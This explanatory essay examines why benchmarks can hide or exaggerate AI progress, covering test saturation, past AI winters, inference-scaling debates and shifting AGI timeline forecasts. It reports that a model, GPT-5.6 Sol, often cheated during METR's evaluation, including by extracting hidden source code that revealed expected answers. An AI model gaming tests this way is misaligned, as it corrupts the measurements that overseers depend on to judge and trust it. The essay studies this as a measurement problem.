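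Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of the insiders' advantage has held up well. The lags in the table range from at least 47 days to about seven months. That is a modest advantage when forecasting AI three years ahead, but most predictions of a stall concern the next year or so, where a few months of inside knowledge can matter a great deal. In mid-December 2024, for example, an OpenAI employee who had seen o3's scores knew that the season's most popular forecast was about to fail.

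## Tests that run out of room

Outsiders could miss an advance even if companies released every model the day they finished it, because a test measures progress only over a limited range of ability.

### Steady progress on an S-shaped curve

Ho and colleagues describe this range with the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, measured on the same scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can both have ratings. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The steepness, α, is high when the questions are all about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything. A mix of easy and hard questions lowers α, and the score climbs gradually. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any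 number into a score between 0% and 100%.

The whole quantity α(C − D) is the model's margin over the test, which is negative when the test is too hard for it. Suppose capability grows at a constant rate, so that the best model's margin rises by 1.65 every year. The table gives its scores on two equally steep tests, the second of which is harder by two years' worth of progress:

| Year | Margin on the easier test | Score on the easier test | Margin on the harder test | Score on the harder test |
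|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.65 | 16% | −4.95 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | −3.30 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 84% | −1.65 | 16% |
| 4 | 3.30 | 96% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.95 | 99% | 1.65 | 84% |

Capability growth never slows in this example, but the score on the easier test rises by 34 points in the second year and only 3 in the fifth. Someone following only that test would think progress had nearly stopped. Someone following only the harder test would see a rise of 3 points in the second year and 34 in the fifth, and might announce a breakthrough.

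Near the top of the curve, the share of wrong answers is a better guide to progress than the score. On the easier test, that share falls from 16% to 3.6% to 0.7% in the last three years, shrinking nearly fivefold each year. Epoch AI similarly notes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. By the formula, the step from 90% to 95% takes 3.7 times as large a gain in capability.

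Progress is just as easy to miss when a test is too hard for the models taking it. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was far better than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Language models had improved greatly by the time OpenAI announced o3, yet the best score before then was only 2%.

Real tests seldom run from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone gives about 25%. Mistakes in the answer key also set a ceiling. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and a model can score higher only by luck or by having memorised the mistakes. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models kept failing had checks that rejected working solutions, which can stop scores from rising even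 as models improve (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*).

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on MMLU

A comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, would have shown a slowdown however good GPT-5 was. GPT-4 scored 86%, up 42 points from GPT-3's 44%, which left at most 14 points to gain. GPT-5 gained only a few, and in 2025 some people cited this comparison to argue that AI was slowing down.

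The same problem affects almost any old test. Most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored more than trivially were saturated before GPT-5 came out, according to Epoch AI. By then, OpenAI's o3 had scored 93% on MMLU, and its smaller o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

One can try to correct for the curve by converting the scores back into margins. Assuming a perfect answer key and allowing for guessing, GPT-4's margin on MMLU was 2.6 higher than GPT-3's, and o3's was 0.8 higher than GPT-4's. The second gain is only 30% of the first, so on that assumption the S-shape alone does not explain the whole difference. But if 6% of the answers in the key were wrong, the gains would be 3.1 and 2.1. Because o3 followed GPT-4 sooner than GPT-4 had followed GPT-3, the rates of progress would then be within about 10% of each other.

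An error rate that few readers would check can determine whether MMLU scores show a sharp slowdown or almost none. Measuring how fast AI improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5 requires a harder test.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-only benchmarks in wide use, from school mathematics to programming. For each one they took the scores of the five best models and asked whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Their saturation index is

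S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

If the five models are tied, R is zero and S is 1. If their scores are far apart compared with the error, S is close to zero. On a test with 10,000 questions, S would be 0.91 if the top five scores ranged from 94% to 95%, and 0.07 if they ranged from 70% to 80%.

The index was 0.7 or more, which the study calls high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 for which it was 0.9 or more. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old. A forecaster who relies on a fairly recent test therefore still has a substantial chance of choosing one that cannot distinguish between the leading models.

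The count depends heavily on how the error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions to stop a few enormous tests from dominating, so they treat a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If they had used the full number, the test with scores between 94% and 95% would not have counted as saturated. When they tried other settings, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated changed little. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate, and the ranking is more reliable.

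The index also measures only how tightly the top models' scores are bunched. Five models that all scored 30% would get a high value, even though the test had plenty of room left. The study calls this stagnation and says it is often hard to tell apart from saturation in practice. The difference matters when judging whether progress has stalled, because bunching at 99% reveals almost nothing about progress, while long bunching at 30% might be a sign of a real obstacle.

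When Akhtar and colleagues analysed many features of the tests together, age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Older tests were more saturated, and larger tests were less saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because tests with more questions have a smaller error. The age trend was modest and, taken alone, not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests. That probably happens, but the logistic formula predicts the same pattern without any such optimisation, since D stays fixed while C rises.

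Keeping the questions secret did not seem to delay saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. It makes sense that secrecy would have limits, because a model that cannot memorise the answers can still become good enough to work them out. Open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones, while tests written by experts were somewhat less likely to saturate than others of the same age.

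### The hardest tests at the end of 2026

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects, have risen most of the way to the maximum in less than two years. The best score on the full set was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025, in a paper with the same name. They thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year, which was slightly optimistic. On February 12, 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, but its model could use tools, so the two scores are only loosely comparable.

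Human experts score about 90% in their own fields. If the best model's margin rose by another 1.65, as in the worked example, its score would reach about 94% in November 2027. So the exam may be useful for only about another year, or less if its answer key contains many mistakes. Its makers have since produced a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests Artificial Analysis described in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

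FrontierMath scores have also risen from near zero, beginning with o3's 25%. Epoch AI has added a set called FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of questions that mathematicians have not answered. Problems with known solutions can hardly cover the whole range of mathematical ability, but a model may improve for months without solving an open problem.

METR (2026) wrote in February that even its enlarged task set was nearly saturated. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Time horizon estimates become erratic at this point because they depend on a handful of tasks. A time horizon has no upper limit, so the estimates don't flatten out at the top as percentage scores do.

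OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the most extreme example. When METR (2026) evaluated it in June, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a range from 5 to 40. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. The difference is more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress even at the fast pace of 2025. A single estimate in this range is not enough to show a stall or a sudden leap.

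Errors in the human task times also matter more near the limit of the tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that these errors tend to inflate the 50% horizons of models in that range. It guessed that a correction might cut those horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. But METR had used only the times of people who completed a task, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

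Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November 2026, which relieved the shortage, and the exponential trend continued, Newsroom America reports. METR can therefore still measure the best public models on software tasks with checkable answers, though only roughly. Its new tasks that require judgment leave models much more room to improve. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for example. But no model produced anything useful when asked to design evaluations. Next year's models could come much closer and still score zero on that task, a drawback FrontierMath also had at first.

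### What joining tests can and cannot fix

No single test covers a long period, but several overlapping tests can. In the worked example, the year-3 model scores 84% on the easier test and 16% on the harder one, so the tests are 3.3 units apart in difficulty. Forecasters can use that gap to compare the year-1 model with the year-5 model, even if the first took only the easier test and the second only the harder one, and find that capability grew at the same rate throughout.

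Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce the scores. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change the fit, so the scale needs a fixed point. It also needs a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to zero and its steepness to one.

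The joined scale also predicts results that were not used to build it. It explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the median individual benchmark explained 62%. A few individual benchmarks did better, but they shared at most 13 models with METR's data, which makes a good fit by chance much more likely.

Combining tests doesn't leave room to measure progress if the best models are already near the maximum score on all of them. If the best model scored 99% on every test, a rise to 99.5% would count as about five months of progress at the pace of the worked example, and a mistake in one answer out of 200 could hide it. In practice, a leading model's combined score depends mostly on the few tests that are still hard for it. Those tests are usually the newest and have few good scores, so their difficulty is the least certain. Ho and colleagues think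 their method probably overestimates that difficulty.

Adding hard tests is becoming more difficult. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that questions are most useful when their difficulty is close to the level of the best models, and that few people can write reliable questions at that level. They predict that the cost of writing them will rise faster and faster as models improve. But their mathematical model assumes this rising cost, and their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts. Programming tasks may avoid part of the problem, since a computer can check the answer to a task that took a person weeks to design.

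Another weakness is that the scale reduces many skills to one number. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test involving images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An Epoch AI researcher found that this was the second most important pattern in the scores, after general capability, and used the name "Claudiness" for being strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. If progress in coding sped up while progress in vision stalled, the single number could rise at its usual rate and hide both changes.

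The choice of tests affects the result too. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data. A steady rise in the ECI is therefore good evidence against a general stall, but weaker evidence about any particular kind of work.

### High scores and reliability

A model that scores 97% might fail on the same 3% of questions every time, or it might fail unpredictably on many more. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish between the two, but the difference matters a lot to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this problem, with questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

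The 544 questions form 136 groups, each containing four slight variations on the same task. The researchers gave every question to 18 models six times and calculated two scores. The ordinary score is the chance of getting a question right on one try. A much stricter score is the chance of getting all four questions in a group right on four tries each.

The five best models had ordinary scores of 96% to 98%, but their strict scores, which count a question only if the model gets it right on all 16 tries, averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both, with 97.8% and 92.4%. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 tries right on only about 70% of the questions. It did much better because it mostly failed on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right on only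 some tries.

Vision accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to help. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

These results do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the benchmark concentrates on known weaknesses. People also make mistakes, even on easy questions, and the human raters answered 91% correctly on the version of each task they saw. The researchers did not ask them to answer 16 times, so nobody knows how people would do on the strict score.

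The strict score leaves more room to see progress. GPT-6.2 Astra's ordinary score was only one point higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which looks as if progress had nearly stopped. Its strict score was nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's 83.4%. Each strict score is uncertain by about four to six points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. The gain from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 was clearer, at eight points in the ordinary score and 24 in the strict one.

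## Slowdowns that were real

In 1984, during a boom in commercial AI, the researcher Drew McDermott opened a panel by warning that expectations were perhaps too high and that the field should act to prevent an "AI winter". The panel introduced the term, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The winter came about three years later. Similar warnings from 2018 to 2020 did not come true, but sceptics have been right on other occasions too.

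### The AI winters

The first winter followed years of confident predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Many programs of the time solved small problems by searching through sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences, and a 15-step problem has a million billion. A computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further.

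The mathematician James Lighthill emphasized this "combinatorial explosion" in his 1973 report to the body that funded British science. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The American defence agency DARPA also cut its funding at about that time, but partly because Congress had told it to fund military projects over basic research. The US government had already cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and support for neural networks had nearly vanished after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple ones had serious limits.

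Most accounts date the first winter from about 1974 to 1980, and in Britain funding did not return until 1983. But Muehlhauser found that historians disagree about how bad it was. One of them, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Research on neural networks also continued on a small scale. Paul Werbos described a way to train networks with several layers in his 1974 thesis, and by 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima had built a forerunner of modern image-recognition networks.

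The next boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers collected from human specialists. By 1986 one, R1, was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 in use by 1988 and 500 more in development, and nearly every large American company had its own AI group. But people had to write every rule by hand, and a new rule could conflict with old ones, so large systems became expensive to maintain. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, thought the systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

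Many companies ran these systems on specialised computers called Lisp machines. The market for those machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less money. DARPA cut its AI budget again soon afterwards. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired, according to H. P. Newquist's history *The Brain Makers* (1994). Most accounts date the end of the second winter to about that time.

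Meanwhile, research on learning and statistics advanced quickly. Judea Pearl published his main book on reasoning with probabilities in 1988. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and IBM researchers began translating text with statistics instead of grammar rules. A forecaster who predicted a stall in 1987 would have been right about expert systems, and about AI companies for roughly six years, but wrong about the methods that later produced modern AI. Hardly any customers could have known that then.

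### Self-driving cars

Forecasts for self-driving cars failed by a wide margin, even though the cars kept improving:

| Forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla: complete autonomy in about two years | December 2015 | Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| John Zimmer, Lyft: most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | September 2016 | Human drivers gave nearly all Lyft rides in 2021 |
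| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day | March 2018 | Waymo gave about 57,000 rides a day in February 2026 |
| Musk: over a million robotaxis on the road the next year | April 2019 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving joint venture, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

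Yet the measured error rate was falling. In California, Google's test cars drove about 1,200 miles in 2015 for each time the human driver had to take over. By 2020 Google's project had become Waymo, and its cars drove about 30,000 miles per takeover. The companies had some freedom in what they counted, so this 24-fold improvement in five years is a rough estimate. It still wasn't enough to replace drivers everywhere, because people are very good at avoiding the worst accidents. Americans drive roughly 90 million miles for each road death.

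Once the cars are safe enough, even in a few places, use can grow quickly. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. It gave about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 a week, in six metropolitan areas, by February 2026, which is a doubling every seven months. The sceptics of 2018 were right about the next five years, but not if they concluded that driverless taxis would never work.

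### Busy fields with little progress

In some parts of AI, forecasters could instead have overestimated progress. Researchers steadily reported improvements, but later tests showed that many were not real.

Research on recommendation systems, which suggest products or films, is an example of a real slowdown. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as suggesting items similar to ones the user already liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat these simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

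The same year, Wei Yang, Kuang Lu and colleagues looked at search in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They collected the reported results on Robust04, a set of news articles and queries from 2004, and found no upward trend. The best result was about a decade old. When they added five recent neural models to a strong older system, only one produced a significant improvement.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim tested methods for metric learning, which trains a network to recognise that two images are similar. New papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of much older methods. When the researchers gave old and new methods the same network and equally careful tuning, the gains over time were marginal. The newer methods had often used stronger networks than the methods they were compared with, and some papers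 had adjusted their settings using the test data.

Suppose an old method scores 60% with careless settings and 69% with good ones. Five research teams each invent a method that scores 70%, compare it with the old method at careless settings, and report a gain of ten points. A reader would count five large advances, but the best available score has risen by only one point.

Search research recovered quickly. By the end of 2019 Jimmy Lin, one of the critics, had published *The Neural Hype, Justified!*, because methods based on Google's language model BERT had produced real gains. BERT came from outside the field, so these gains would have been hard to predict from the history of search alone.

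Large language models also have this problem, though less so because outside groups compare them on the same tasks. *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich, describes a test of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on 100 programming problems. Its score rose from 52.5% to 65.5% when the testers changed its tools, the information it received and the feedback on its work, but not the model itself. A company that gave only its newest model the better tools could report a similar gain without having improved the model.

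### Longer thinking in 2025

The first reasoning models raised hopes that training on mathematics and code would also make AI better at everyday tasks, just as training models to follow instructions had improved them on almost everything users asked for. But during 2025 it became clear that the gains from reasoning training were not spreading in the same way, as 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, explained in a podcast recorded in January 2026. Models that were much better at mathematics still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. Many people thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code were starting to change this, but 80,000 Hours attributed any improvement to direct training on that kind of work.

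The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised a different concern, that much of the progress had come from letting models think for longer. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers and estimated what it would have scored if it had written no more than the older model. Any advantage it still had at that length came from training alone. He attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning:

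| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, which works out at a gain of about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. The company pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model but pays for training only once, so more training would be a cheaper way to improve a popular model if it worked equally well. However, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's later analysis of OpenAI's models, estimated that reinforcement learning typically takes 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer. Companies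 could afford increases of that size at first only because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden will last. The most capable model may be expensive at release, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, by roughly five to ten times a year according to 80,000 Hours's summary of the reply. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about a year and a half to two years. In an extreme case, OpenAI cut the cost of one level of performance on the ARC-AGI puzzles from $4,500 a question to $11 in about a year. Epoch AI also thinks that Ord's data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that the method has probably become more efficient since the models he studied.

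A ten-hour job should take a model more computation than a ten-minute one, just as it takes a person more time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same job. If a new model does better at the same fraction of the human price, the gain does not come from spending more on thinking.

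Ord's percentages also depend on treating training and thinking time as separate, although the training taught the model to use the time. Several researchers told 80,000 Hours that older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, no matter how long they could think. On such tasks, extra time helped very little without the training.

Ord's claim about costs was better supported than his claim about the pace of progress, for which he gave no dated forecast. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the top ECI score rose at about 19 points a year, faster than the 14-point trend since 2024. But the index doesn't measure price, so each step may still have become more expensive, as he expected.

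### The case for a slowdown after 2026

*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, *The Next Web*, November 10, 2026) reports on AI100, a study that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 2026 panel concluded that using ever more data and computation had produced the main advances since 2021, but that new high-quality data were running short and computation for the best models cost too much. It expected the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning.

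The panel did not predict a slowdown. Its last conclusion was that if the current pace continued, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. Lucy Smith (2026) lists this conclusion in full in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel was mostly describing the change of method that followed the disappointing pretraining runs of 2024, and measured progress did not slow after that change.

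The shortage of data may also be less serious than it sounds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to find out which had done more to improve pretraining. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the data had done more. Most of the improvement came from better filtering and from text generated by models, neither of which requires people to write more. The study cost at most about $100,000 in computing, so it provides little evidence about whether the same methods keep working at the scale of the largest models.

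Ramez Naam's September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, sometimes comes up in the same debate, but it is about whether AI progress will become explosive. Some researchers expect this to happen through a loop in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop is one in which each gain leads to another of equal size, Naam's estimate means that each gain would lead to another only 10% to 20% as large. An initial gain of ten points would then grow to a total of between 11 and 12.5 points. Such a loop adds somewhat to progress, and Naam's argument does not imply that progress will fall below its present rate. Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of other technologies.

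Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computation. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but six weeks later METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

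The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a version of the argument that is consistent with METR's result. According to Smith, they accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Progress could then speed up as long as spending grows fast enough, and slow down when it no longer does.

Patel replied that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly once they could practise on problems with checkable answers. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts new text, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that choosing a measure that models can't exploit is most of the work. Patel answered that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out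 to work for text and images in general. This is a reasonable answer about past breakthroughs, but people chose those measures and judged the results, and it is not clear how well AI would do that.

Limits on power and chips are the strongest reason to expect a slowdown, which 80,000 Hours places at around 2032. The AI industry has grown so fast partly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from the rest of the economy. If this continues, AI will by then use so large a share that little will be left to take. The next step up might also need a single training run costing $1 trillion or more. After that, computation could grow only as fast as the world builds new chip factories and power stations.

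The limits are not very close. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that companies could probably train a model with about 10,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030, and that power and chips would be the tightest constraints. Political opposition could make training at that scale harder. According to Constantin, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

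Even a sharp fall in the growth of computation would not stop progress. Suppose training computation now grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit three times as useful every year. Effective computation then grows 12-fold a year. If training computation grew by only 50% a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computation would grow 4.5-fold. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective computation, so progress would slow by about 40%. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need computation to find better algorithms, or smaller if AI takes over more of their work.

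### Warning signs from past slowdowns

Before both AI winters, and again with self-driving cars, AI worked in a demonstration or a narrow setting but did not spread as widely as its supporters had promised. Funders withdrew because they had paid for that wider use. In recommendation and metric learning, the reported improvements disappeared at an earlier stage, as soon as researchers compared the methods fairly.

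Falling investment was a late sign of a slowdown. The AI industry's revenue was still in the billions of dollars in 1988, a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Wide adoption did not prevent a slowdown, since most large American companies had an AI group just before the second AI winter. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 88% of organisations now use AI, which is only mildly reassuring given that history.

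Investment was not falling in late 2026. In November, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Share prices did fall that month. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) put the Nasdaq 100's losses after the data-centre votes at about $1.8 trillion. A fall in share prices can make it harder to raise money, but it doesn't mean companies have cut spending yet.

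The evidence on deployment is more mixed. The AI100 panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns and wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way." However, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Customers clearly found the products worth paying for, but the revenue may not cover the cost of building ever larger data centres. If it doesn't, investors could pull back even while the models are still improving.

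A loss of funding would hurt AI research more today than it did in the earlier winters. LeCun's 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 parameters and took three days to train on one workstation, so his group could keep working while AI companies were failing. Researchers today could still improve algorithms on a small budget, but they could not train the next frontier model, so losing funding could cause a real slowdown even if the methods still worked.

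## How forecasters moved their dates in 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that somebody would announce the first general AI system in July 2031. By January 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, the median had moved 28 months later, to November 2033, although the best models had improved at least as fast over that year as in earlier years. It then moved earlier, to April 2033 on February 26, 2026, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki. The latest reading from Metaculus, taken some time between mid-May and the autumn, is November 8, 2030, eight months earlier than the forecast at the start of 2025.

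These swings are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. The middle half of the latest distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so the median could move by two years without making either the old or the new date surprising.

### Why opinion turned twice

Hopes were high at the start of 2025. OpenAI had just demonstrated o3, Sam Altman wrote that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. During the year, forecasters learned that training on mathematics did little for everyday tasks and that longer thinking was expensive. They also returned to two older worries. Models did not learn on the job as a new employee does, and nobody made visible progress on that in 2025. Automating coding might also leave the rest of AI research as slow as before.

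Programmers were among the first to change their minds again. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he had tried some new coding tools and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", as recounted by Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

The models had changed much less than Karpathy's opinion of them. Wiblin's explanation is that they had become reliable enough at each step for people to trust them with long jobs. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish without a mistake in 8% of attempts, or in 61% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a useless tool useful, and users will feel that progress has suddenly sped up.

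Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had recorded an episode in January explaining why forecasters had moved their dates later. By July he was calling it possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published, and he had moved his own dates about a year earlier. His reasons included useful agents arriving about a year early, the growth of AI companies' revenue, and new evidence that longer thinking cost less than he had believed. He did not cite METR's time horizons as a reason, because they had grown as he expected.

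### Greenblatt's case for later dates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his timelines in August 2025. GPT-5 had just come out, but he explained in a comment published by Redwood Research that the release mostly gave him an occasion to write up what he had learned over the year. In January he had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

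He also found that time horizons were growing faster than before, but the even faster progress he had thought possible, such as an eight-hour time horizon by August, had not happened. He now thought most ways to reach full automation before 2028 would involve a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend.

Greenblatt thought models would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He gave them only about a 25% chance of doing so by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks they could complete to double every 96 days. He then expected it to take roughly another two years before AI could do all the engineering in AI research, and perhaps three to 18 months more before it could do the rest. Any of these stages could go faster than he expected, but AI would meet the 2029 date only if several did.

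He changed his view of the early 2030s much less. His new figures implied a 30% chance for the period between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033, up from 25%. Steady progress made the trend more trustworthy, which gave him a reason to raise the 2033 figure, but he thought the absence of a jump mattered more.

Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, six months later, they doubled every 104 days on METR's main estimate, or about every 180 days if METR's public tasks are excluded. His forecast was therefore somewhat slow on the main estimate, but almost exactly right without the public tasks.

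By April 2026, he had raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, slightly higher than in January 2025. He gave the new estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* and described his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shifted when he thought about them again.

The next month, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance that AI would be doing AI research without humans by the same date at more than 60%. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he said he based this view on public information. The gap between his estimate and Greenblatt's was about twice as large as the change in Greenblatt's own estimate since August.

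### The AI Futures Project

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might take over its own development during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. Many readers still treated the title as a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

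Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have since revised their dates several times as part of a group called the AI Futures Project. They have also changed the milestone they forecast, so the rows below are only roughly comparable:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: AI rapidly improving itself; Lifland: superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
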